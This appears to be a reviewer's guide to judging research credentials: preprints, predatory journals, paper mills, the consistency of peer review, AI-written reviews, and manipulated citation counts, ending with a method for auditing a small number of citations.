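SocArXiv's three-month pause on papers about AI exempted work accepted by a peer-reviewed journal and some empirical studies of AI in society. Its March 2026 policy covers the use of LLMs in papers on any subject. Authors may use them for translation, literature searches, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it. They may not use generated text verbatim or invent human subjects. Moderators look for grand theories with fanciful equations, "proposed framework" papers that make big claims on little support, and untestable claims. Cohen writes that moderators will rely on human judgment and stay out of a technological arms race. arXiv, by contrast, uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers.

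Zenodo's list of unsuitable content includes:

- raw AI output submitted as a research paper;
- AI-generated surveys without substantial original analysis;
- fabricated or unsupported findings presented as empirical results;
- raw AI output uploaded as a primary research artefact.

In a companion page, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, Zenodo asks authors to disclose substantive AI use, but it will not remove a record merely because they failed to. It also allows AI as a tool but not as the source of the research, a rule that does not address whether the ideas are correct. Zenodo is cautious about removing disputed claims grounded in research, because they may still be part of scientific debate.

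Stricter screening will also turn away some sound work. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn objected to arXiv's rejection of a paper for lacking sufficient original or substantive research. Hahn argues that preprints exist so that other researchers can make that judgment after a paper is posted. A repository's rejection, like a forum's, is not a technical review.

Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, questions whether a large volume of papers is harmful in itself. Hahnel, who founded the repository Figshare, imagines 1,000 papers of which 100 are useful, and then 100,000 of which 1,000 are useful. The second case gives science ten times as much useful work, but a reviewer's chance of finding something useful in a randomly chosen paper falls from 10% to 1%. Hahnel concedes that somebody else has to do the checking. A person who uploads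 a theory of gravity without being able to assess its mathematics leaves that work to physicists.

### The Spinellis case

In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens and Delft who had neither written nor submitted it. *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025) reports that the article had a valid Crossref DOI. The journal had a valid serial number and appeared in Google Scholar. A colleague found the article there and, going by its title, asked Spinellis to summarize it for a newsletter.

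The text was formulaic, the evidence it mentioned was missing, and it never cited the works in its reference list. Spinellis downloaded the whole journal and examined the 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations. At least 48 seemed to be mostly AI-generated. Some carried the names of professors at well-known universities, two of whom had died years before the articles came out. Spinellis suspects that the publisher used these names to make the journal look respectable to authors, whom it charged $500 an article.

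The sample was not random and the classification relied partly on judgment, so 48 of 53 is not an estimate for the whole journal. Ten highly cited articles all seemed to be written by humans. Some authors may also have been misled. One told Spinellis that the editors may offer researchers authorship on articles the journal has already published.

After Spinellis publicized the case, the journal's site went offline, then came back without the false article. The article's DOI was still registered when Spinellis wrote the study. The DOI system had worked as designed, because Crossref recorded the author name the publisher supplied. Spinellis proposes that authors should have to approve any link between a DOI and their ORCID, and that ORCID should verify its users' identities. Until such checks exist, a reviewer who finds a very poor paper under an applicant's name should ask whether the applicant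 wrote it.

Spinellis used Crossref's records to trace the DOI's prefix to a publisher in Indonesia with eleven titles. A reviewer can do the same for an unfamiliar journal in a few minutes.

### What a deposit is good for

Spinellis also put the study's data and scripts on Zenodo, where other people can use them to check the research. The deposit has a DOI, the same kind of identifier that made a fake article look respectable. It includes copies of the journal's articles, so readers can still examine the evidence if the journal changes its website again.

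A deposit can also show that a text existed by a certain date. According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns an identifier only when it announces a paper and cannot backdate the identifier. *Submission Version Availability* explains that arXiv keeps every public version as part of the permanent record, partly to help verify who had an idea first. A deposit can show, for example, that an author made a prediction before running the experiment, provided that the experiment also has a reliable date.

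Keeping versions also lets people cite a specific version. This matters for software and datasets, where a small change can alter a result. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI. An arXiv DOI always leads to the latest version, so a precise citation also needs the version number.

A reviewer can learn more from a deposit's contents than from its existence. The version history shows whether the main claim changed after criticism, or whether an impressive number disappeared without explanation. arXiv requires authors to give a public reason when they withdraw a paper, and it keeps the full text of earlier versions available (*Withdrawing an article*). Many revisions are not a bad sign in themselves, since careful authors correct mistakes.

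The attached files are worth opening. A paper that reports an experiment on an AI model might come with the prompts, the model's raw outputs and the scoring code, or with only a PDF or a link to an empty code folder. Some authors have good reasons to withhold material, such as prompts that make a model produce dangerous instructions, but they can say so in the description. The author's other deposits are also worth checking, since twenty papers on unrelated subjects in one month would raise the question of how carefully each was checked.

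The reviewer can then compare the deposit with the application's description of it. An applicant can accurately list the paper as "Preprint, Zenodo", but "Published by CERN" is misleading because CERN runs the website and has not endorsed the paper. An applicant who offers a DOI as proof of peer review has made a false claim, perhaps innocently, and the reviewer can give them a chance to correct it by asking who reviewed the paper.

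## Journals, conferences and claims of peer review

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Nobody enforces a standard for the term, so an applicant who calls a paper peer-reviewed may mean that three specialists checked it for mistakes, or that a journal charged a fee and accepted it without reviewing it.

In machine learning, the most respected venues are conferences. NeurIPS is one of the largest, and its 2021 chairs describe how it works in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Almost every paper had at least three reviewers, who did not know the authors' names. The authors could reply to the reviews, and a more senior researcher called an area chair then recommended a decision. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions that year.

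Workshops are smaller meetings that run alongside a conference. Each has its own organizers, who usually review papers more lightly than the conference does and often welcome unfinished work. Journals vary even more in how they review papers. Some do not review them at all, while PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, judges whether a study is technically correct and leaves readers to judge its importance.

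### Predatory journals

A predatory journal charges authors fees but misrepresents or skips the peer review it promises. In 2019, 43 researchers, publishers, funders and others met in Ottawa to agree on a fuller definition. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) gives that definition, which covers journals and publishers that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They provide false or misleading information, depart from good editorial practice, lack transparency, and request papers aggressively and indiscriminately.

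The definition leaves out the quality of peer review. The group decided that outsiders cannot currently assess it, because many legitimate journals also keep their reviews secret. The group also left out intent to deceive, since a dishonest journal can be hard to tell from an honest one with little money.

Lists of good and bad journals disagree for similar reasons. The librarian Jeffrey Beall kept a well-known blacklist until 2017, using informal judgments that critics found opaque. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a list of approved journals, relies mainly on what publishers report about themselves, and a new journal cannot apply in its first year. Grudniewicz and colleagues counted more than 90 checklists for spotting predatory journals and found that only three drew on research evidence. Some checklists penalize a sloppy website or the word "international" in a title, though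 honest journals may have either.

### The 2013 sting

Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013) tested journals directly. The journalist John Bohannon wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and used a program to generate hundreds of versions with different chemicals, lichens and cells. Only the treated cells received alcohol, which is toxic to cells, and the main graph contradicted its caption. Harvard biologists helped him make the flaws obvious to any competent reviewer.

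Bohannon sent one version to each of 304 publishers of open-access journals, which charge authors instead of readers. By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The rest had abandoned their websites or were still deciding. About half of the acceptances came without any sign of review. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

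These rates limit the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. If a journal accepts 62% of bad papers, then even if it accepts every good one, a good paper is only about 1.6 times (1/0.62) as likely to be accepted as a bad one.

| Publishers that reached a decision | Accepted the flawed paper | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 1.6 |
| Listed in the DOAJ | 45% | 2.2 |
| On Beall's list | 82% | 1.2 |

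Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another journal. If each journal has a 45% chance of accepting a bad paper, and the decisions are independent, an author who tries up to five journals has a 95% chance of getting it published.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in *The Science "Sting"* (2013) that Bohannon had tested no subscription journals for comparison. The sting therefore cannot show that open access causes bad review, but it does show that many journals promised peer review and did not deliver it. One could also object that Beall's list supplied nearly half the publishers, but Bohannon replied in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that the DOAJ's publishers had done badly too. The DOAJ was already drafting tighter criteria at the time, so its 45% figure should not be applied to the journals it lists today.

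A famous publisher did not guarantee proper peer review. Journals hosted by Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer accepted the paper. PLOS ONE, which critics had accused of poor quality control, asked about research ethics and then rejected it on scientific grounds. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) concluded that neither list accurately identified which journals would provide review.

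Publishing in such a journal is not evidence of misconduct. Bohannon's investigation began with Aline Noutcha, a Nigerian biologist who submitted a real study of mosquitoes to a journal she believed was free. The publisher asked for $150 after accepting it, and a friend eventually paid a reduced fee of $90 for her. Other authors know what they are buying and want a line on their CV, and a reviewer cannot tell from the journal's name which kind of author submitted a paper.

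### Paper mills

Paper mills sell whole manuscripts to existing teams, or individual places in the author list before or after a journal accepts the paper, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024). Some also sell citations. The price depends on the buyer's position in the author list and on the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles (Wittau and Seifert, *How to fight fake papers*, 2024).

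Paper mills need journals that will accept their manuscripts. In 2022, one offered Bernhard Sabel, the editor of a biomedical journal, $1,000 per published article, multiplied by the journal's impact factor, in return for faster publication. Sabel pretended to be interested, and the company claimed to have more than 100 manuscripts a month. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the exchange.

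A few compromised editors can do a lot of damage, even at PLOS ONE, which caught Bohannon's fake paper. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used the journal's public record of who edited each article to flag 45 editors, mostly for accepting an improbable number of papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticized on the website PubPeer. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones.

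The study also followed a company that guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. The list grew from 14 titles in 2018 to 86 in 2024. When the index Scopus dropped some of the journals, the company replaced them.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all publications doubles every 15 years. More people now look for such articles, which may make the growth look faster than it is, but most experts think the great majority remain undetected.

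To estimate what share of papers are fake, researchers run a detector on a large sample and correct for its mistakes. If *s* is the share of fake papers that it catches and *f* the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags, then

share that are fake = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Sabel and colleagues used a simple points system based on the authors' details. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper mill articles and an equal number of presumed genuine ones. The last row of the table applies the formula to both methods. The cancer study has a range because two tests of its model gave different false alarm rates.

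| | Sabel and colleagues | Scancar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened | 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023 | 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 |
| Share flagged | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| Fake papers caught | 94% | 87% |
| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 1% to 4% |
| Estimated share that are fake | 5.8% | 7% to 10% |

The cancer estimate may be too high. Many of the genuine papers used to test the model came from elite journals or Nordic countries, and the model may wrongly flag ordinary papers more often than these. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers are fake, about 30% of the flags are false. If only 3% are fake, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, the same calculation gives about 60%. In either case, a flag is a reason to look at a paper more closely, but it is far from proof that the paper is fake.

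The points system would be especially unfair to independent researchers. It gives a paper one point each for a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with few publications and a country with many paper mill retractions, and it flags any paper with three points. It would flag a paper by an honest researcher in India who uses a private address and lists their own small institute.

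Neither estimate covers AI research. The nearest evidence comes from conferences run by the engineering society IEEE, many of which publish work on computing. Richardson and colleagues looked for "tortured phrases", odd rewordings of standard terms that can result from disguising copied text. They found an abnormal number of articles with such phrases at 183 of 19,969 conferences (under 1%). At least seven conference series had the problem every year they ran.

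### How often honest reviewers disagree

Careful reviewers with no motive to cheat also reach different conclusions. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS chairs picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
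| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Acceptance was still informative. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. But about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its review again.

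Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. A reviewer who finds an error in an accepted paper therefore can't assume that the conference's reviewers noticed it and judged it harmless.

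Conferences also give the papers they rate highest a talk or a "spotlight", which applicants often mention. In 2021, when one committee chose a paper for a talk or spotlight, the other accepted it in any form 52% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary accepted papers. The chosen papers were therefore barely more likely than other accepted papers to be accepted by a second committee.

Agreement between committees would not prove that they were right, because, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 conference, instead compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the citations those papers had received seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go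 with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. They advise against relying so heavily on publications at top conferences when judging individual researchers.

### Reviewing load and AI-written reviews

Both experiments took place before reviewers had ChatGPT, and conferences have grown since. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers for reasons unrelated to their content, about 2% of submissions, which implies roughly 25,000 submissions in total. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper, and authors with four or more papers must help review or organize.

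Some of these reviewers have an LLM write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them as entirely AI-written. The result is credible because the detector classified no reviews from 2022 that way and had a low false alarm rate in Epoch AI's test. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose LLM use and holds them responsible for what the model writes.

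Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores, which could let weak papers through. The comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, since reviewers who use it may already be more generous or less expert. Nobody has yet repeated the two-committee experiment to see whether decisions have become less consistent.

In 2026, ICML offered a choice of two rules on AI use in reviewing. The stricter one banned reviewers from using AI, and authors could insist on it for their own papers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who broke the rules. ICML also deleted every review by anyone who had agreed to the ban and then used an LLM for more than half of their reviews, according to the LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty*. Readers can't infer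 anything about a paper's quality from this kind of rejection, and the reviewer at fault may have been only one of the paper's authors.

### AI safety work without a journal

The lack of a peer-reviewed version is only weak evidence against a piece of AI safety work, because so much work in the field appears only as preprints, forum posts or laboratory reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of substantive safety work and 80% of other work has no peer-reviewed version. The likelihood ratio of having none is then 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, which lowers a 5% chance that the work is substantive to 3.2%. In a field where only 5% of substantive work lacks a peer-reviewed version, with the other figures unchanged, having none would lower the chance to 0.3%.

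Rejection is also weaker evidence against a paper than it may seem. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. A funder can learn more from a named expert's detailed public critique of a forum post than from an unfamiliar journal's acceptance of a paper.

### Checking a venue in a few minutes

To check a claim about a machine learning conference, a reviewer can start with OpenReview, the website where many of these conferences run peer review. The paper's page normally names the venue, which shows whether "accepted at NeurIPS" means the main conference or a workshop. The reviewer should also look for the decision itself, because ICLR makes submissions and reviews public before deciding, so a page on the site does not prove acceptance. In 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers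 private unless the authors agreed to release them.

Public reviews are worth reading. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A 5 meant they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and a 3 meant they had not. If a paper has three favourable reviews, each with a confidence of 3, none of those reviewers carefully checked the proof.

For an unfamiliar journal, the reviewer can read its description of how it accepts papers and then skim the titles in a recent issue. One journal that Richardson and colleagues examined covered HIV care but had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals they checked most thoroughly, 34% to 99% of articles were outside the stated subject. They also used Retraction Watch's list of hijacked journals, which are legitimate titles that a fraudulent publisher has taken over. Fast acceptance is a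 weaker warning sign, since PLOS ONE once encouraged its editors to be quick.

The names on an editorial board need checking too. Science found that one journal still listed the chemist Maria Raimo as a reviewer more than a year after she had asked it to remove her name. The journal had sent her only one paper, which was so bad that she thought it was a joke, and published it over her objections. Emailing a listed editor at their university address, rather than one supplied by the journal, can establish whether they handle papers for the journal.

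The reviewer can also ask the applicant for the referees' reports, since most people who publish a reviewed paper will have received some and can forward them. In the sting, most of the reviews that journals sent dealt only with layout, formatting and language, so a report that discusses the paper's method or evidence is a good sign. An applicant who received no reports may not have known that the journal skipped the review, and the paper can still be judged as a preprint.

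## Citation counts

If other researchers cite a paper because they have read it and found it useful, its citation count reflects many separate judgments, while acceptance by a journal usually reflects a few. But the count depends heavily on the database used, and sellers offer citations for a few dollars each.

Applicants often also give an h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of an author's papers have at least *h* citations each. An author whose four papers have 10, 6, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3.

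### Why the totals differ

Google Scholar, a free search engine, collects papers automatically. An author can post a PDF on a personal website, with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a list headed "References" at the end. Google Scholar's software should normally find the file within several weeks, according to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*. Software also extracts the references, and nobody enters or corrects them by hand. Google Scholar indexes preprints, theses and technical reports alongside peer-reviewed papers, and groups different versions of the same work.

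Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that cover selected publications. An independent board chooses what Scopus includes. Web of Science belongs to Clarivate, whose own editors assess each journal against 24 quality criteria. They require external peer review of research articles and remove journals that stop meeting the criteria, according to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*. Since late 2025, the Web of Science platform has also carried Research Commons, a separate collection of more than 32 million publications outside the selective Core Collection (KTU Library, *Research Commons*, 2026). An applicant who says a paper is "in Web of Science" could mean either collection.

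For AI safety researchers, how a database treats preprints probably matters most. Scopus shows some preprints on authors' profiles but doesn't record citations to or from them, according to its help page *What are preprints?* A preprint with 40 Google Scholar citations, all from other preprints, would therefore have none in Scopus.

Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) compared the coverage of six citation databases in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, using about three million citations to 2,515 papers. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar had 88% of all the citations found across the six databases, Scopus 61% and Web of Science 48%. The data are from 2019, and the papers were highly cited work from 2006 that Google Scholar itself had listed as classics. The gap is probably wider for a recent preprint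 cited mostly by other preprints.

Databases also get their references from different places. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes a paper with a single citation on Google Scholar and far more on Dimensions, another database. The extra references were in the metadata that publishers send to Crossref but not in the articles themselves, so Google Scholar, which reads the PDFs, missed them. OpenAlex, a free database, drops any reference to a document it does not index, while Scopus and Web of Science keep a minimal record of it, according to *OpenAlex* (2025).

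A citation count means little without the name of the database and the date it was checked. A reviewer comparing two applicants should look up their counts in the same database.

### Manipulated profiles on Google Scholar

The most thorough test of Google Scholar's citation counts is by Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, a preprint that the journal *Scientific Reports* published in 2025. To find out who relies on these counts, they first emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten top universities in May 2023 and received 574 replies. Most respondents considered citations when evaluating candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of those who did took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

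The team then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, starting from two of the authors' own and following the lists of co-authors. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They kept authors with at least 200 citations, at least 10 publications, and one year in which citations rose tenfold and the rise made up at least a quarter of the author's total. This left 1,016 people.
2. They looked for authors whom a single paper had cited at least 18 times, which is extremely rare. This left 114.
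3. They chose five of the most extreme cases, ignoring papers that the authors had written themselves.

They matched each of the five with an ordinary author who had a similar field, career length, and number of publications and citations. In the year when their citations peaked, the suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations on Scopus than on Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for the matched authors. A Scopus count little more than half the size of a Google Scholar count is therefore normal, and an honest researcher who publishes mainly preprints could have an even larger gap.

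Ibrahim and colleagues examined the ten papers that cited each author most often. For one suspicious author, all ten papers contained the same 45 references to the author's work. No paper cited a matched author more than 15 times. In 18 of the 50 papers citing the suspicious authors, the author's work appeared in the reference list but was never cited in the main text. One of these papers was two pages long and listed the author's work 29 times. Since the team chose the five suspicious authors for being extreme, the comparison shows what blatant manipulation looks like but not how common it is.

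To test how easily someone could build such a profile, the team invented a researcher at a fictional university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news that cited only the fictional author's work, and tried to upload them to four sites. The team could not meet arXiv's requirements for new authors. The preprint servers OSF and Authorea accepted the papers after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them immediately. Google Scholar then credited the fictional author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, making them the 36th most cited researcher on fake news.

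Both numbers follow if each of the 20 papers cites the other 19:

20 × 19 = 380 citations.

Every paper then has 19 citations, so the h-index is 19. More generally, *n* papers that all cite each other produce *n*(*n* − 1) citations and an h-index of *n* − 1. The real arrangement was slightly different because some references were to papers the team had never written. Google Scholar indexed and counted those too.

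Authorea deleted the papers two weeks after they appeared, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar. Someone inflating a profile could therefore delete the evidence and keep the citations. Among the papers citing the five suspicious authors, 32% had disappeared from their host sites, though Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether the authors or the sites had removed them.

### Citation mills

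One suspicious author had received many citations from papers on a ResearchGate account linked to a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The team contacted this citation mill in the name of their fictional author. The mill charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100, and promised they would come from peer-reviewed journals. The team bought 50 and supplied ten of the fictional author's papers for the mill to cite.

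All 50 citations came from five papers, so each must have cited all ten. Four of the five appeared 33 days after the purchase and the last after 40 days. Those four discussed political questions about fake news but were in one special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the text, and the other three left out 69%, 73% and 90% of theirs. The papers also contained blocks of references to other authors, and all five included the same 18 references to one of them.

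Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, describes another, cheaper seller, whose WhatsApp advertisement from April 2025 offered 100 citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client whose annual citations had risen from 135 to 1,223 between 2023 and 2024. Many came from two fake journals, one of which had published an article dated 2015 that discussed ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. Another article was about the foundations of buildings, but ten of its 25 references were to literary criticism by one author. Richardson estimates from a rough count of repeated references that the operation had dozens of clients and perhaps hundreds.

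Citations sell for $3 to $6 each, so buying enough to impress a reviewer costs very little compared with the value of a grant or a visa. In Spence's terms, the price is too low to deter weak candidates. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* reports that sellers offer packages of 10, 25 or 50, and a purchase of that size would not produce the spike that Ibrahim and colleagues looked for.

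Using a selective database removes many of these citations but not all. Richardson found irrelevant citations to the same client in journals that Web of Science indexes, from publishers including Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature. Woelert also warns in *Why Citations Are Moribund* (2026) that the problem extends to Web of Science. Publicly exposing such citations doesn't reliably get them removed either. In 2024 Richardson gave a pet cat, Larry, an h-index of 11 on Google Scholar. Google removed the cat's citations within a week of the news coverage, but nearly a year later it had not removed the citations from fake papers that Richardson had also exposed.

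In some fields, high citation counts may be associated with bad work. A Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, covers a study of 33,159 cancer papers in 20 high-impact journals. Papers that resembled paper-mill products received up to twice as many citations as the rest, partly because they cited one another. The software that flagged these papers makes mistakes, and nobody has done a similar study of AI safety.

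### The c²-index

Bought citations tend to arrive in bulk, so Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the c²-index, which measures how concentrated an author's citations are. It is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. It resembles the h-index but counts citing papers rather than the author's own.

Suppose six papers cite an author 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times. Four of them cite the author at least three times, but only two cite the author at least four times, so the c²-index is 3. The fictional author's 20 papers, each with 19 references to the others, give an index of 19. The 50 bought citations alone give an index of only 5, because they came from five papers.

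An index of 45 means that at least 45 papers each cited the author 45 times or more, for a total of at least 2,025 citations. In a random sample of 900 Google Scholar profiles, the highest index was 25, and few were above 10. The five suspicious authors had indexes between 23 and 45.

A researcher can also earn a high score honestly. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that other papers may cite a pioneer's work dozens of times each, and some Nobel laureates have an index above 40. To account for this, they multiply the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from the papers counted in it. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this adjusted index, because citations from those papers were a small part of their total. Four scientists who had been involved in public scandals over peer review, self-citation or self-publishing all scored above 5.

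The adjusted index does not work for newcomers. In the example above, the four papers that cite the author at least three times supply 15 of the 17 citations, or 88%. The adjusted index is 3 × 0.88, or about 2.6, higher than any Nobel laureate's. A few colleagues building on a new researcher's work could easily produce this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the large-scale distribution only for scientists with at least 100 citations, so a reviewer should not apply it to anyone with fewer.

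Mills could also evade the index by planting only one citation to each client per paper, which would keep it at 1. A high index is still a useful reason to look at the citing papers when an established applicant has a suspicious spike in citations. Google Scholar does not list a paper's references, so somebody has to collect them from each citing document to calculate the index.

### Who planted the citations

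Even clear evidence of planted citations may not show who planted them. The link to the person who benefits is strongest when the citations come from that person's own papers. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes ten short documents that appeared under the name of a postdoc in China within two days on TechRxiv, an engineering preprint server. Five of them each cited 37 papers, and the postdoc was an author of every paper cited, for a total of 185 self-citations. In the other five, nearly two-thirds of the references were to the postdoc's work.

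The postdoc's Google Scholar citations rose from about 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. A researcher working with Retraction Watch recalculated the h-index under different rules:

| Citations included | h-index |
|---|---|
| All citations on Google Scholar | 19 |
| Without self-citations | 13 |
| Without sources that have little or no peer review | 12 |
| Without either | 9 |

The last two figures may be too harsh, because the recalculation treated conference papers as barely reviewed. The postdoc's h-index on Scopus was 14. The postdoc did not reply to Retraction Watch, and IEEE, which runs TechRxiv, said it was investigating.

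Citation counts are a much weaker signal when the citations come from fake papers, as in a 2026 case described in Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*. Data scientist Elle O'Brien followed a Google Scholar listing to an SSRN paper that had supposedly cited her. The paper was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. None of its six listed authors existed, though three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. Its reference list included many irrelevant papers, and two researchers benefited most from the citations.

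Liebel looked at one of these researchers' conference papers, which then had 91 citations. Only four came from papers published by the main computing and engineering societies, and the others came from preprint servers. Liebel opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it and found that none contained the reference, though fifteen fake papers on SSRN did. Liebel found the originals of the fake papers by searching for distinctive technical terms that an LLM would be unlikely to change when rewording text.

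Both researchers deny involvement. One told Retraction Watch that he had noticed the abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the sites to remove the papers. He suspects someone impersonated him. The other told Baltes that he never uses preprint websites, and asked SSRN to remove the paper because the irrelevant citations could damage his reputation. SSRN has since removed all 15 papers.

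Liebel and Baltes point out that someone could plant citations to discredit a colleague. This would cost no more than planting them to help a client, and the two look the same on a profile. A mill might also cite uninvolved researchers to make its reference lists look more natural, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

LLMs can invent citations that involve real researchers without anyone intending it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that a journal editor contacted the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about an AI-invented citation involving her work. Google Scholar counted nonexistent papers in the fictional-author test, so errors like this could end up on a real researcher's profile.

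A reviewer who finds planted citations should leave them out of the count and judge what remains. If the applicant quoted the inflated total, the reviewer can ask when they noticed the increase and whether they reported it. An applicant who never checks their citation profile may reasonably not have noticed.

### Auditing a small count

New independent researchers often have 5 or 15 citations, which is too few for reliable statistical comparison. If two equally good papers each attract ten citations on average, one could easily get 7 and the other 13 by chance, even if each citation arrived independently. Citations often come in clusters, such as several from one research group, which makes small totals vary even more. The h-index is no better, because an h-index of 4 requires at least 16 citations, so anyone with 15 can't exceed 3. A paper that is a few months old may have no citations because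 nobody has had time to write and post a paper that uses it.

But a reviewer can open 15 papers one by one. An audit has four steps:

1. **Remove self-citations.** Compare the authors of each citing paper with the authors of the cited work. Researchers have good reasons to cite their own earlier papers, but these citations do not show that anyone else found the work useful. Citations from regular collaborators are worth marking too.
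2. **Check that each citing paper exists and contains the reference.** Open the document itself, since the listing may be wrong. If it has disappeared, look for a withdrawal notice or another copy. If the topic seems unrelated, check whether its authors exist.
3. **Find the sentence that cites the work.** Search the text for the author's name or the reference number. A reference that appears only in the bibliography shows nothing about the work's influence.
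4. **Ask whether the sentence uses, tests or merely lists the work.** A paper uses the work if it depends on its method, code, data or result. It tests the work if it tries to reproduce a result or looks for a case where the claim fails. Many citations just list the work with several others on the same subject.

Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, makes a similar distinction for journals. Ansorge wants authors to submit a report stating why they cited each source, what they took from it (such as a method, data or a result) and possibly whether they view it favourably. Even real citations can mislead readers about who originated an idea. In one published passage about the water used to make traded goods, Ansorge found recent papers cited for concepts that other researchers had introduced decades earlier. An applicant whose work is cited this way has done nothing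 wrong, but the citations do not show that the applicant originated the idea.

Here is what the audit might find for an applicant with 15 citations. The numbers are invented.

| What the reviewer finds | Citations |
|---|---|
| The applicant's own later papers | 4 |
| The citing document does not contain the reference | 2 |
| The reference appears only in the bibliography | 1 |
| The text lists the work among others | 5 |
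| The citing paper uses the applicant's code | 2 |
| The citing paper tests the main claim | 1 |

The reviewer should read the last three carefully. If an unconnected team used the code to monitor a different AI model and reported that it worked, that is far better evidence than the total of 15 citations. The paper that tests the claim may be the most informative, but it could count against the applicant, since failed and successful replications both add one to the citation count. The five papers that only list the work show that other people know about it, which is weak evidence in its favour.

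The audit should take an hour or two, or less if the reviewer starts with the papers the applicant considers most important. An AI model can speed it up by finding each citing sentence. Ansorge got promising results from Google's Gemini on individual citations, but it failed when asked to check a whole manuscript at once, and paywalls kept chatbots from reading many sources. Today's AI agents can handle much longer tasks, but the reviewer should still check the quoted sentences against the papers, because a model can invent a quotation.

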